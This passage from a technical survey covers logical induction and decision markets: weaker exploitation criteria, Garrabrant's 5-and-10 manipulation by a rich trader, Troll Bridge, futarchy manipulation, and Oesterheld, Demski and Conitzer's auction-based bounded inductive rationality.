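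In a logical inductor, prices are still moving, so the trader cannot rely on getting its dollar back. Appel concludes that the criterion seems to restrict "the dance of the traders as they approach the limit" and not the limit itself.

### Would a weaker definition be better?

Appel's post suggests two ways to weaken the definition of exploitation. One would ignore a trader's gains unless they occur in a set of worlds with positive probability under some suitable measure. It may be unreasonable to demand protection in a world that nobody could specify, and no program can list the digits of the cheapest path. If one could, a theorem in *Logical Induction* would keep the prices along that path above some fixed level. The other proposal would require a trader's net worth to grow towards infinity and stay high. The trader in the example would not meet this requirement, because in any given world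 it is at −1 dollar on most days and rich only briefly.

The commenter argues that constant prices can fail even if only lasting gains count. A trader looks for a sequence of sentences such that the combination of the first $n$ costs at most $2^{-n}$ dollars, and spends $2^{-n}$ dollars on each combination. This buys at least one share at each step, while the total cost never exceeds 1 dollar. If a combination proves too expensive, the trader sells it and every later one for what it paid, then tries another sentence. Once its choices settle, it keeps the shares, so its net worth grows without bound in the world where all the sentences are true. The comment only sketches how to make the trader's tests continuous.

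Ignoring improbable worlds doesn't solve the problem on its own either. Suppose every sentence on level $m$ costs $2^{-m}$ dollars, as if coin tosses determined the string. On level 10, Appel's first trader holds 1,024 shares of each of the 1,024 sentences in turn. One of them is true in any world, so in every world there is a day when the trader is 1,023 dollars ahead. Its gains are therefore unlimited in all these worlds, not just in a rare one.

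Constant prices can pass if both changes apply. When prices obey the laws of probability and never change, every trade is fair by those prices, so a trader's net worth averages zero over all worlds, weighted by the prices. Suppose it never falls below −1 dollar but grows towards infinity in worlds with a combined probability of 1 percent. At some point it would exceed 1,000 dollars in worlds with a combined probability of at least half a percent. Those worlds would add more than 5 dollars to the average, and the others could subtract at most 1 dollar, so the average could not be zero.

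The measure has to come from outside the market being tested. Suppose a market lets the price of an undecidable sentence fall to zero. A trader can profit from this mistake only in worlds where the sentence is true. The market's final prices give those worlds no weight, so if those prices were used as the measure, the test would miss the mistake.

Abram Demski has described unpublished work on a weaker criterion that allows constant prices. Roughly, it counts only money that a trader actually makes. Demski reports a theorem that any method of setting prices that meets the weaker criterion for every deductive process also meets the original one. Demski credits Sam Eisenstat with most of the work on the proof. The theorem doesn't apply to the final prices, because they meet the weaker criterion only for the process that produced them. According to another description of the same work, the two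 criteria agree whenever the prices are computable.

Demski calls Appel's result puzzling but far from damning, and notes that logical inductors come to trust their later prices more than their current ones. The criterion looks too strong as a definition of good final beliefs, since it rejects the limiting prices of reasoners that satisfy it. It may not be too strong as a test for algorithms, because the weaker version would not admit any new general-purpose algorithm if the reported theorem is correct.

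### Waiting until earlier bets are nearly settled

*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) applies Budgeter, almost unchanged, to a stream of observations instead of proofs. The market contains traders for many incomplete models, each of which covers only some features of the stream. For example, a model might specify only that every second digit repeats the digit before it. A forecaster dominates a trader if the trader cannot make unlimited profits while its losses are limited. Kosoy proves that for any finite or infinite list of traders, some forecaster dominates them all, with no limit on the traders' computing time. With suitable traders, the forecasts almost surely converge to every model on the list that is true of the stream.

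Kosoy's traders bet only when their expected profit is at least some fixed fraction of the amount at stake. To avoid tying up too much capital, a trader places a new bet only if its open bets can change its total winnings by no more than 1 dollar. Otherwise it waits until enough of its earlier bets have settled, whereas the trader in the return-on-investment lemma shrinks its bets as its capital runs out.

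A trader that reaches the 1-dollar limit on open bets doesn't have to stop betting forever. Because the forecaster dominates the trader, the trader's expected profits must almost surely add up to a finite amount. Suppose these profits total 50 dollars and each is at least a tenth of its stake. The stakes then total at most 500 dollars, so after some day the open bets never exceed the limit and the trader can bet whenever it sees an error. The later errors must therefore also shrink to zero.

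Like the logical induction criterion, dominance puts no limit on how long this takes. In the forum discussion *Some Criticisms of the Logical Induction paper*, a critic called Rob objects that only finitely many traders have entered the market on any given day. If the algorithm stopped adding traders after some astronomically large number, the guarantees would fail, but nobody alive would see a different price. Rob compares this with looking for the root of an equation by trying every fraction in an arbitrary order, which eventually gets as close as you like but is useless in practice.

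Kosoy agrees that dominance is too weak by itself, but defends it as a first step and gives a stronger bound. If trader $k$ never loses as much as $b$ dollars, its profit is at most

$$\frac{\sum_j\sum_c \xi_j\,\zeta_c\,c}{\xi_k\sum_{c>b}\zeta_c},$$

where $\xi_k$ is the weight of trader $k$ and $\zeta_c$ the weight of a budget of $c$ dollars. The paper's weights are $1/k^2$ and $1/c^3$. With these, the tenth trader can make at most about 6,800 dollars if its losses stay below 3 dollars. Kosoy describes the bound as a limit on the number of mistakes and not on the time they take. In practice it is useful only if the traders that matter come early in the list, and Kosoy would put simple ones first.

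Kosoy also points out that the traders in the paper make only bets of limited size. Their weighted bets therefore have a finite sum, and they could all trade from the first day instead of joining one at a time. This would resolve Rob's complaint about late entry, but traders far down the list would still have very little influence at first.

### Making sellers hold full collateral

In Demski's *Market Logic* posts, a trader must hold a dollar for each share it has sold, but the money from the sale can count toward that dollar. If a share costs 70 cents, a trader with 30 cents can sell one, because the sale brings its cash to 1 dollar. A trader with 70 cents can buy the share, and the market maker bears no risk. If the price later falls to 50 cents, the seller can buy the share back and finish with 50 cents, a profit of 20 cents.

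This rule takes far less computation to check than Budgeter's because it doesn't consider plausible worlds. It only requires adding up a trader's cash and the shares it owes, but it ignores logical connections between bets that could limit a seller's losses.

In *Market Logic II*, Demski works out what logic such a market follows if its goods never have to settle at 0 or 1 dollar. A sold share together with its collateral is worth 1 dollar minus the price of the good G, so it acts as "not G". Selling that position gives back G, as double negation should. But suppose "G or H" is a contract that pays whichever of the two is worth more. If G costs 40 cents, "not G" is worth 60 cents, and so is "G or not G", which would be worth a dollar in classical logic. Similarly, "G and not G" is worth 40 cents instead of nothing.

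Another version of "or" pays the sum of the two prices, up to 1 dollar. "G or not G" is then worth 1 dollar, but "G or G" is worth 80 cents even though G alone is worth 40. Both versions agree with classical logic if every good is worth either 0 or 1 dollar.

Demski suggests reading the result as a logic of vague ideas. The result also shows that the Dutch book argument for requiring the prices of a sentence and its denial to add up to 1 dollar works only if the bets are certain to settle. The posts sketch the market but do not prove that its prices converge or are calibrated.

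The table compares these rules, along with the weaker definition of exploitation.

| Rule | What it allows | What is lost | What is kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited money for traders that enforce axioms | these traders can outbid all others | a definite price if the axioms conflict | agreement with consistent axioms, as Hobson and Xu expect |
| Appel's share limit | as many shares a day as the copy has dollars available in its worst case | the logical induction criterion and the fast response to proofs | the main theorems, by Appel's argument |
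| Counting only lasting gains in worlds with positive probability | constant prices that obey the laws of probability | protection against gains in worlds with zero probability | a limit on lasting gains in all other worlds |
| Kosoy's waiting rule | new bets while open ones can change winnings by at most 1 dollar | opportunities that arise while too much capital is tied up | convergence to every true model on the list |
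| Full collateral | sales backed by 1 dollar per share | credit for logically linked bets, and classical logic for goods that never settle | limited losses and a cheap check |

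## Can one rich trader control what an agent decides?

When an agent uses its market to choose actions, the prices determine which bets ever settle, whereas in the earlier sections the facts that traders bet on did not depend on the prices. Such an agent might check how good a result the market expects from each possible action if the agent takes it, then take the action with the highest figure. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017), Scott Garrabrant describes how a single trader with most of the money could make this agent choose the worse of two actions forever, without losing any money.

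### Conditional contracts

The agent's estimates come from conditional contracts, which are bets that the market cancels if a stated condition is false. Someone who pays $c$ dollars for a contract on B given A receives 1 dollar if A and B are both true, nothing if only A is true, and the $c$ dollars back if A is false.

A trader can build this contract from the ordinary shares that Garrabrant and colleagues define. It buys one share of "A and B" and sells $c$ shares of A, where

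$$c=\frac{\mathbb P(A\wedge B)}{\mathbb P(A)} .$$

This is the usual formula for the probability of B given A, and at this price the sale exactly pays for the purchase. If A costs 40 cents and "A and B" costs 30, then $c$ is 75 cents.

| | One share of "A and B" bought | 0.75 shares of A sold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B true | +1.00 | −0.75 | +0.25 |
| A true, B false | 0 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
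| A false | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The refund needs no special rule, because both kinds of share are worthless if A is false.

The agent estimates an action's utility, which is between 0 and 1, by averaging the prices of several such contracts. This average is the action's conditional expectation. Ten contracts, for example, would be on "utility is above 0", "utility is above 0.1" and so on up to 0.9, all given the same action. If the action is certain to give a utility of 0.5, five of the contracts are worth 1 dollar and five are worth nothing, so the average is 0.5.

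### The 5-and-10 example

Every day, Garrabrant's agent can take either 5 dollars or 10 dollars. Its utility $U_n$ is a tenth of the amount it takes, so the 5 gives 0.5 and the 10 gives 1. Its choice on day $n$ is

$$A_n=\begin{cases}5 & \text{if } \mathbb E_n(U_n\mid A_n=5)>\mathbb E_n(U_n\mid A_n=10),\\ 10 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The seemingly easy choice between 5 and 10 is a standard test for theories of how an agent should reason about actions it won't take. The LessWrong entry *5 and 10* describes one version, in which an agent knows that it always picks the larger sum. The agent supposes that it picks the 5, infers that the 5 must be the larger sum, and takes it.

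In Garrabrant's version, a rich trader causes the mistake by selling contracts on the 10 until the conditional expectation of the 10 is close to zero, while keeping the conditional expectation of the 5 at about 0.5. The agent takes the 5 and gets a utility of 0.5, so the trader's bets on the 5 were accurate and cost it nothing. Because the agent did not take the 10, the market cancels every bet on the 10. The trader therefore has as much money as before and can do the same thing the next day.

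Suppose the rich trader has 90 dollars and a rival that knows the true payoffs has 10. At a price of 10 cents, the rival can buy 100 contracts on the 10, and the rich trader can just cover its possible loss of 90 cents on each. The price therefore settles at 10 cents, as in Manski's market of traders with fixed budgets. The agent would take the 10 if the price reached 50 cents, but the rival would need at least half the money to push it that high. It can't earn the money, because the market cancels its winning bets too.

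The trader keeps its wealth because its bets on the 10 are cancelled when the agent takes the 5. The bets tie up capital until the deductive process establishes what the agent did, since in some plausible worlds the agent takes the 10 and the trader has to pay. The proof that the agent took the 5 rules out those worlds and releases the whole stake. Garrabrant assumes that this proof arrives before the next decision. If it takes longer, the trader can still use the trick on days that are far enough apart.

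The trader has to be accurate about the action the agent takes. If it pushed the expectation of the 5 up to 0.9, the agent would take the 5 and get 0.5, and the trader would lose money. But it can set the expectation of the other action to any value.

Traders in real markets could use the same trick. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed futarchy, in which conditional markets choose government policies. In a comment on *Futarchy Fix*, a 2017 post by Abram Demski, one reader objects that a rich person could bet that a policy will have terrible results, so that nobody ever tries it, then get the money back and bet again. The reader calls this "the futarchy exploit" and says it causes the failure in the 5-and-10 example.

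### Random exploration

If the agent sometimes takes the 10 whatever the market expects, the rich trader has to pay. Garrabrant describes an agent that takes any action to which the market assigns a probability below some small number $\varepsilon$. Traders cannot learn that the agent will never take the 10, because it takes the 10 whenever they become too sure that it won't.

Suppose the agent explores the 10 about once in 100 days, and the rich trader sells just enough contracts to hold the price slightly below 50 cents. The rival stakes its 10 dollars each day and usually gets them back. Each time the agent explores the 10, the rival's money doubles, so after three explorations, or about 300 days, it has 80 dollars. The rich trader then has only 20 dollars left and can no longer keep the price down. If the rich trader started with a thousand times as much money as the rival, this would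 take nine explorations, or about 900 days. According to Garrabrant, the exploring agent learns to take the 10 on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of days.

The agent keeps exploring after it has learned the right answer. Taking the $5 on 1 percent of days costs it only 5 cents a day on average. But if one option were disastrous, an agent that explored it with a probability of 1 percent on each decision would have a 95 percent chance of taking it at least once in 300 decisions.

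Garrabrant's deeper objection is that exploring an action can have different consequences from choosing it. Suppose the agent receives the sum it takes plus 100 times the market's probability that it will take the 5. (Garrabrant also rescales the total to lie between 0 and 1.) An agent that takes the 5 on 99 percent of days receives $5+99=104$ on each of them. When it explores the 10, it receives $10+99=109$, because the traders did not know it was about to explore and the market's probability is unchanged. The agent learns that the 10 is better and switches. The market's probability for the 5 then falls to 1 percent, and the agent receives only $10+1=11$. Exploring the 5 now gives $5+1=6$, so the agent has no reason to switch back.

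In this example, exploration correctly measures what happens if the agent takes the 10 on a single day when the market expects the 5, but not what happens if it becomes the kind of agent that takes the 10. Garrabrant expects the same fault to make an exploring agent betray an opponent that tries to imitate it. The opponent can't foresee a random betrayal, so each one looks profitable, and the agent learns to betray. The opponent gradually learns to expect this, but the agent still sees no connection between its own choice and the opponent's.

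### Funding rival traders

A commenter on Garrabrant's post suggested changing the market rather than the agent's actions. Whenever the agent faces a decision, the market would add well-funded traders that bet on every action, so that the price of "the agent takes the 10" never falls below $\varepsilon$. The commenter hoped this would make the rich trader lose its wealth.

Sam Eisenstat replied that it would not, because the market cancels a conditional contract whenever the condition turns out false, however probable the condition seemed beforehand. In the earlier table, the total is zero if A is false, whatever A cost. The rich trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the 10. For Garrabrant's exploring agent, the new traders could make things worse, because that agent explores only when the price falls below $\varepsilon$, and the new traders would keep the price from falling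 that low.

The commenter also asked whether a trader with most of the wealth was a realistic danger or just a convenient example. Eisenstat answered that the behaviour of logical inductors is hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often have to consider worst cases. He expected problems found this way to correspond to real ones in very capable agents, but called that a difficult question.

### How a proof can overwhelm the rich trader

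Alex Appel challenges the 5-and-10 example itself in *Passing Troll Bridge*. Under the standard budget rule, a trader can buy any number of shares if the purchase can't lose money in any plausible world. In the 5-and-10 example, the definition of utility implies that the agent's utility is 1 if it takes the 10. Suppose the deductive process proves this before the agent decides. A contract on "utility is above 0.9, given that the agent takes the 10" then pays 1 dollar if the agent takes the 10, and otherwise the market refunds its price. A trader who buys the contract at 10 cents can gain 90 cents and can't lose anything.

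Budgeter therefore lets a trader with a budget of 1 dollar order a million of these contracts. The rich trader has to sell them and could still lose 90 cents on each, so its 90 dollars cover only 100 contracts. The orders can't balance until the price is close to 1 dollar, and at that price the agent takes the 10. Appel imagines a "plucky little trader" that waits for the proof and then orders the largest number of contracts it can name. That number grows so fast each day that a trader with a fixed fortune can't sell enough contracts to match it.

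Appel concludes that Garrabrant's argument does not show that a logical inductor can lead the agent to take the 5 forever. Appel also strongly suspects, but does not prove, that the order in which the process outputs its proofs could make any given logical inductor settle on either action.

The challenge works only if the payoff can be proved in time. In the 5-and-10 example it easily could be, because the payoff follows from a one-line definition. But as another commenter on Garrabrant's post explains, the example is meant to illustrate decisions where the agent can't prove what an action would lead to and has to generalise from experience. In those decisions, the small trader has no riskless bet, so the rich trader stays in control.

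### Troll Bridge

A market that always follows proofs has a different problem. In *Troll Bridge*, Demski describes a decision problem in which an agent wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll, and he credits the results to Eisenstat. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as random exploration or an inconsistency in its logic. An agent that crosses because it expects to get across is safe. In Appel's version, crossing safely gives a utility of 1, staying gives 0.5, and being on the bridge when it explodes gives 0.

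The agent nevertheless refuses to cross, because of Löb's theorem. This theorem applies to theories such as Peano arithmetic. If such a theory proves "if S has a proof, then S is true", it also proves S. Let S be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up". The argument then has four steps:

1. Suppose S has a proof that the agent knows, but the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent believes what it has proved, so it expects crossing to be worse than staying. It must therefore be crossing because it is exploring or because its logic is inconsistent.
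3. In either case, the troll blows up the bridge. So if S has a proof, S is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, S has a proof.

From then on, the agent crosses only when it explores, and the troll blows up the bridge every time. Demski points out that the agent would refuse to cross even if the explosion were only a millionth of a point worse than staying, since it is certain of the explosion. He also reports that an exploring agent with a logical inductor might cross safely for a long time and then stop when it finds the proof, but he omits the details.

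One commenter thought the agent's reasoning was sane, because an agent that can act only on proofs would have to be inconsistent to cross, so it shouldn't cross. Demski replies that a chess player should work out what a move would lead to before rejecting it as one only a madman would play.

### The enforcer

The second step of the argument requires the agent to believe any proof it finds. Under the standard budget rule it will, because a proof lets small traders place enormous riskless bets. Appel's alternative rule prevents such bets by limiting the number of shares a trader can trade. A rich enough trader can then keep the price of a safe crossing high even after the agent finds a proof that the bridge will blow up. The second step therefore fails, and the argument no longer produces such a proof.

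Appel therefore deliberately adds a rich trader, called the enforcer, which buys contracts on the agent getting high utility given that it crosses. The enforcer starts buying when their price falls below 51 cents and is willing to spend all its money by the time the price reaches 50.5 cents. As long as it has enough money, the expected utility of crossing stays above 0.505. The enforcer starts trading late enough that the expected utility of staying remains within 0.005 of 0.5 from then on, so the agent crosses.

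The enforcer controls the agent in the same way as the rich trader in the 5-and-10 example, but its bets don't get cancelled, because the agent keeps crossing. Suppose the agent explores on 1 percent of days and crosses on half of those. The enforcer gains at least 49 cents per contract on the 99 percent of days when the agent chooses to cross, and loses at most 51 cents per contract on the half percent of days when exploration leads to an explosion. On average, it gains about 48 cents per contract.

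A run of early explosions could let the other traders overpower the enforcer. Under Appel's rule, those traders together can trade at most about 7 shares at first, and their limit rises only by what the enforcer loses. If the enforcer starts with $100, it would have to lose $46.50 before the two sides' limits were equal, at 53.5 shares each.

Appel does not prove that this is unlikely. The argument relies on a conjecture similar to gambler's ruin, the classical result that a gambler who keeps playing an unfavourable game eventually goes broke. Appel is "extremely confident" that such a gambler would also very probably never catch up with a much richer opponent.

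If each day's bets settle before the next day's trading and exploration is truly random, the conjecture can be checked directly. Let $C$ be the other traders' limit, and suppose they sell a fraction $f$ of it. An explosion multiplies $C$ by at most $1+0.51f$, and a safe crossing multiplies it by at most $1-0.49f$. With the probabilities above, the expected value of $C^{12}$ never rises, whatever $f$ they choose, because

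$$0.005\,(1+0.51f)^{12}+0.99\,(1-0.49f)^{12}+0.005\le 1 \quad\text{for } 0\le f\le 1 .$$

The chance of $C$ ever growing $k$-fold is therefore at most $k^{-12}$. To match the enforcer, $C$ would have to grow from 7 to 53.5, which has a chance of less than one in ten billion.

This calculation doesn't cover late results. Appel's version allows them, but has to assume that they arrive in an unbiased order. If the process proved explosions promptly but delayed most proofs of safe crossings, the enforcer could run out of money while winning nearly all its bets. The designer also has to know in advance that crossing is the right choice, and Appel calls the construction "horribly hacky". In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski looks for a different solution, in which the agent crosses while still giving every proven sentence a probability of 1.

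### What decision markets need

Economists and computer scientists study the same difficulty in decision markets, where people bet on the results of several possible actions and a decision maker then picks one. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) shows that even a trader without unusual wealth can have a reason to mislead. Suppose a manager wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives developer A a 60 percent chance and developer B 80 percent, but an expert believes the correct figures are 70 and 80. If the expert honestly raises A to 70, the manager hires B, cancels the bets on A and pays the expert nothing. If the expert also pushes B below 70, the manager hires A, and the expert expects to be paid for improving the forecast for A.

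Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can reward honest forecasts only if every action has some chance of being taken, whatever the forecasts are. Their solution is to divide each payment by the probability of the action. If $d_a$ is the probability of action $a$, and $s_a$ is what the expert would expect to earn from an ordinary prediction market about that action, the expert's expected payment is

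$$\sum_a d_a\cdot\frac{s_a}{d_a}=\sum_a s_a .$$

The probabilities cancel, so the expert gains nothing by influencing the decision. This guarantee covers one forecast at a time, so an expert who trades repeatedly may still profit from misleading others. If an action has a 1 percent chance of being chosen, the decision maker also has to multiply payments for it by 100, and the worst-case cost grows without limit as that chance approaches zero. Chen and colleagues doubt that a manager would credibly commit to sometimes hiring the slower developer.

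If budgets limit the rich trader's losses, larger payments would not weaken it in the 5-and-10 example. If every payoff is multiplied by 100, the rich trader's 90 dollars cover one contract instead of 100, and the rival's 10 dollars also buy only one. The price stays at 10 cents per dollar of payoff, and each side loses the same amount as before if the agent explores.

### The recent debate about futarchy

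In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), the blogger Dynomight argues that conditional markets can rank actions wrongly even if nobody tries to manipulate them. In one example, coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time, while coin B has a 59 percent chance of always landing heads and otherwise always lands tails. The market flips whichever coin has the higher price, pays 1 dollar for heads, and refunds bets on the other coin. A trader should pay more for B, because if others discover that B always lands tails, its price will fall and the trader will get a refund. Bolton Bailey ran such a market, in which everyone would learn the truth about B a day before trading closed. Until then, traders priced B far above A.

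Hanson replies in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025) that this bias appears only when new information arrives between the price and the decision. He would hold a market just before each decision, include waiting as an option, and let people with inside information trade. Nate Soares, in a comment on Dynomight's post, argues that the bias also disappears for any trader whose own purchase would cause the flip, since that trader can't count on a refund. These replies answer much of the coin example, but they don't address a rich manipulator. As Soares notes, better-informed traders can't win the manipulator's money if bets on the rejected action never settle.

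*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* puts numbers on this. Two firms compete for a government contract, and the worse firm has more money to spend on the market. In 1 percent of cases officials decide by a coin flip and the bets settle. In the rest they cancel the bets but still follow the higher price 80 percent of the time. By keeping its own price higher, the worse firm wins the contract 79 percent of the time through the market and risks its stake only half a percent of the time. If the contract is worth $B$ dollars, the firm comes out ahead on average as long as its stake is below

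$$\frac{0.99\times0.8}{0.005}\,B\approx158\,B .$$

An honest trader would have to tie up a similar sum to oppose the firm, and would be paid just as rarely. Traders inside a reasoner have no government contracts to win, so this motive doesn't apply to them. But the rich trader in the 5-and-10 example needs only a large starting weight and a program that makes the wrong bets.

Settling bets on ordinary decisions as well would test prices more often, but it would bring back a bias. The same essay imagines a market that approves a wasteful monument because people expect approval only when the economy is strong. If the market approves it in 90 percent of good times, replacing 5 percent of decisions with coin flips lowers that only to 88 percent, so the price still mostly reflects the economy. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways to manipulate markets that decide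 on proposals by the expected value of a digital token, and concludes that human reviewers have to screen the proposals.

A reply in the discussion of *Futarchy Fix* suggests charging directly for influence by having investors fund actions instead of betting on predictions. Those who funded the chosen action would lose money if it did badly.

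## What happens when hypotheses must pay to choose the action?

A hypothesis that must pay to choose an agent's action can't keep the agent away from a good option for free. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) design an agent on this principle in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*. In their theory, a hypothesis is a program that recommends one of the available options and promises a reward for taking it. The hypotheses bid before each decision, and the highest bidder chooses the action, pays its bid and receives the reward that the action actually brings.

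### Promises, tests and records

In each round $t$, the agent sees a finite list of options, picks one and gets a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. It also states an estimate $v_t$ of that reward. The theory assigns no reward to the options the agent doesn't pick, so it requires no facts about what would have happened if the agent had picked them.

Oesterheld and colleagues require that the agent does not overestimate, meaning that in the long run its average estimate is no higher than its average reward:

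$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t-r_t)\le 0 .$$

This is a weak demand on its own. An agent that always takes the worst option and estimates a reward of 0 meets it.

A further requirement, called coverage, stops the agent from ignoring good advice. Let $h_t$ be the reward that a hypothesis promises in round $t$. If $h_t$ is higher than $v_t$, the agent rejects the hypothesis in that round. To have grounds for rejecting it again and again, the agent must sometimes follow its advice. A test set $M$ for the hypothesis is a set of rounds in which the agent took the recommended option, and the hypothesis's empirical record on those tests is

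$$\sum_{t\in M,\ t\le T}(r_t-h_t).$$

The agent covers a hypothesis if it rejects the hypothesis only finitely many times, or if the record in the rounds when the agent rejects it falls towards minus infinity. An agent that meets both requirements for every hypothesis in some class, such as all programs that run within a certain time limit, is a boundedly rational inductive agent.

Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a sure payment $x_t$ and a remote binary digit of pi, which pays 1 or 0. One hypothesis recommends the sure payment and promises exactly $x_t$. Because the payment always matches the promise, the hypothesis's record stays at zero. The agent can therefore reject it only finitely many times, and the agent's estimate must eventually be at least $x_t$. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, this hypothesis gains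 0.01 per test on average, so the estimate must also eventually be at least 0.49. The same holds for every promise below 0.5. Since the agent may not overestimate, it has to earn on average at least the larger of $x_t$ and 0.5. To do that, it must take the digit when $x_t$ is below 0.5 and the sure payment when $x_t$ is above 0.5, in nearly every round.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that a simpler theory, which drops the promises and compares hypotheses by their average reward, can favor a worse hypothesis. Suppose the options are numbers, and the agent's reward is the number it picks. One rule picks the largest number. A worse rule picks the smallest number above 0.5 if there is one, and the largest number otherwise. If the agent happens to test the good rule mainly when all the numbers are small, the worse rule will have the higher average. With promises, the good rule can promise the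 largest number each time and always deliver, so the agent cannot keep rejecting it. Testing at random would also remove the bias, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't want the theory to depend on randomness that the environment cannot predict.

### The auction

The auction keeps a wealth $w_t(i)$ for each hypothesis $i$. A hypothesis bids its promise or its whole wealth, whichever is smaller. The agent follows the highest bidder and adopts the winning bid as its own estimate $v_t$. The winner's wealth then becomes

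$$w_{t+1}(i)=w_t(i)+r_t-v_t+A(t,i),$$

where $A(t,i)$ is an allowance, new money that each hypothesis receives on a fixed schedule. Losing bidders pay nothing and receive only their allowance. No hypothesis bids more than it has, so wealth never becomes negative.

The table shows an auction without allowances. Hypotheses A and B each start with a wealth of 1. A promises 0.6, but its option always yields 0.5. B promises 0.55, and its option yields that amount.

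| Round | Wealth of A | Bid of A | Bid of B | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

A loses 0.1 each time it wins. After five wins it can bid only 0.5, and B wins every round from then on. The agent has overestimated by 0.5 in total, the same amount A has lost.

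Without allowances, though, bad luck can permanently exclude a good hypothesis. Suppose an option pays 1 or 0 with equal chances, and a hypothesis with a wealth of 1 recommends it and promises 0.49. Its only rival offers a sure 0.4. There is a one in four chance that the first two tries pay nothing, which leaves the hypothesis with 0.02. It can then never outbid the rival, so the agent takes 0.4 in every later round, even though the other option averages 0.5. The hypothesis's record stays at −0.98, a shortfall far too small to justify rejecting it forever.

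Oesterheld and colleagues therefore require each hypothesis's total allowance to grow without limit. Any finite total would leave some losing streak from which a good hypothesis could not recover. But the average amount that the auction hands out per round, to all hypotheses together, must shrink to zero:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}A(n,i)=\infty\ \text{ for every } i,\qquad \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i}A(n,i)\to 0 .$$

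If hypothesis A in the table received an allowance of 0.1 every round, it could promise 0.6 and deliver 0.5 forever. The allowance would cover its losses, and the agent would never switch to B.

The schedule $A(n,i)=1/(n\,i^2)$ meets both conditions. After a million rounds, the first hypothesis on the list has received about 14.4, and all the hypotheses together about 24, or 0.000024 per round. If A is first on the list, it still wins an auction from time to time. Each time, it saves up from 0.50 to just over 0.55, pays everything it has to win, and gets 0.50 back. Saving the extra 0.05 takes about 5 percent of the time elapsed so far, so A wins about once in 50 rounds around round 1,000, and about once in 50,000 around round 1,000,000.

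### Why the auction meets both requirements

If the hypotheses start with no money, their total wealth after $T$ rounds is the total allowance plus all rewards minus all winning bids. The agent's estimates are the winning bids, and total wealth is never negative, so

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t-r_t)\ \le\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_i A(t,i).$$

Dividing by $T$ gives an average overestimate that is at most the average allowance, which shrinks to zero.

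To prove coverage, suppose a hypothesis outpromises the agent infinitely often but wins only finitely many auctions. After its last win, its wealth only grows and eventually passes 1. No promise can exceed 1, so from then on it bids its full promise. The agent's estimate is the highest bid, so the hypothesis can no longer outpromise the agent, which contradicts the assumption. The hypothesis must therefore win infinitely often, and the agent tests it each time.

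Whenever the agent rejects the hypothesis, the hypothesis must have less wealth than it promised, and so less than 1. This means its payments so far exceed its rewards by more than its total allowance minus 1. The allowance grows without limit, and the hypothesis never pays more than it promises, so its record in those rounds falls to minus infinity.

The auction takes far less computation than the logical induction algorithm, because it only runs the hypotheses and compares their bids. The designer can add new hypotheses as slowly as they like, so the agent needs only slightly more time than the hypotheses themselves. It needs that extra time because otherwise a hypothesis could calculate the agent's choice, recommend a different action and promise a reward of 1. The agent would reject that hypothesis whenever its own estimate was below 1, and could never test it.

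### What a rich hypothesis can and cannot do

In the 5-and-10 example, a rich trader keeps the agent away from the 10 with bets that the market always cancels. The auction doesn't allow such bets, because a hypothesis can make promises only about the option it recommends. To keep the agent from taking the 10, which gives a reward of 1, a hypothesis must win the auction by recommending the 5, which gives 0.5. If an honest hypothesis can afford to bid 1 for the 10, the rich one must also bid 1, and loses 0.5 each time it wins. With a wealth of 90, and ignoring allowances, it can win at most 179 times, even if it wins every tie.

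Wealth still matters if the honest hypothesis is poor. A rival that promises 0.5 for taking the 5 receives exactly that and loses no wealth, so the honest hypothesis must save more than 0.5 before it can win. After one win, it receives a reward of 1 and can bid in full from then on. Under the schedule $1/(n\,i^2)$, the third hypothesis on the list has saved enough by round 51, but the tenth needs about $3\times10^{21}$ rounds. The schedule $1/(\sqrt n\,i^2)$ also meets the conditions, and under it the tenth hypothesis needs only about 660 rounds. However, its limit on overestimation is looser, at about 0.0033 per round over the first million rounds. The theory requires only that the agent eventually learns to take the better action, so it gives no reason to prefer either schedule.

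The agent also never completely stops trying bad options. Suppose the first hypothesis on the list promises 1 for an option that pays nothing, while a reliable rival bids 0.5. Coverage requires the agent to test this promise infinitely often. The hypothesis pays more than 0.5 each time it wins, so under the first schedule it can win at most 28 times in a million rounds. That does little harm if the mistakes are ordinary, but a single try could be too many if it does permanent damage. The theory doesn't account for such damage because it includes only the immediate reward of each choice.

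### Guarantees for sure and random payoffs

If a fast program can always identify an option with reward at least $L_t$, the agent's average reward is at least the average of the $L_t$, up to an error that shrinks to zero. The proof uses a hypothesis that recommends this option and promises $L_t$. Its record never becomes negative, so the agent can reject it only finitely many times. After the last rejection, the agent's estimate is always at least $L_t$, and an agent that doesn't overestimate must receive at least that much on average. In particular, a Dutch book cannot keep taking money from an agent that can decline to bet.

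A similar guarantee holds for random payoffs. If an option's payoffs are independent and a fast program can calculate their means $\mu_t$, the agent eventually averages at least as much as those means. The hypothesis in this proof promises slightly less than $\mu_t$ because, if it promised exactly $\mu_t$, its record would fluctuate like the score in a coin-tossing game, and the agent could keep rejecting it at ever lower points. Oesterheld and colleagues prove the same result for payoffs that are not random, such as digits of pi, provided that no program as fast as the agent can pick out a subsequence with a different average.

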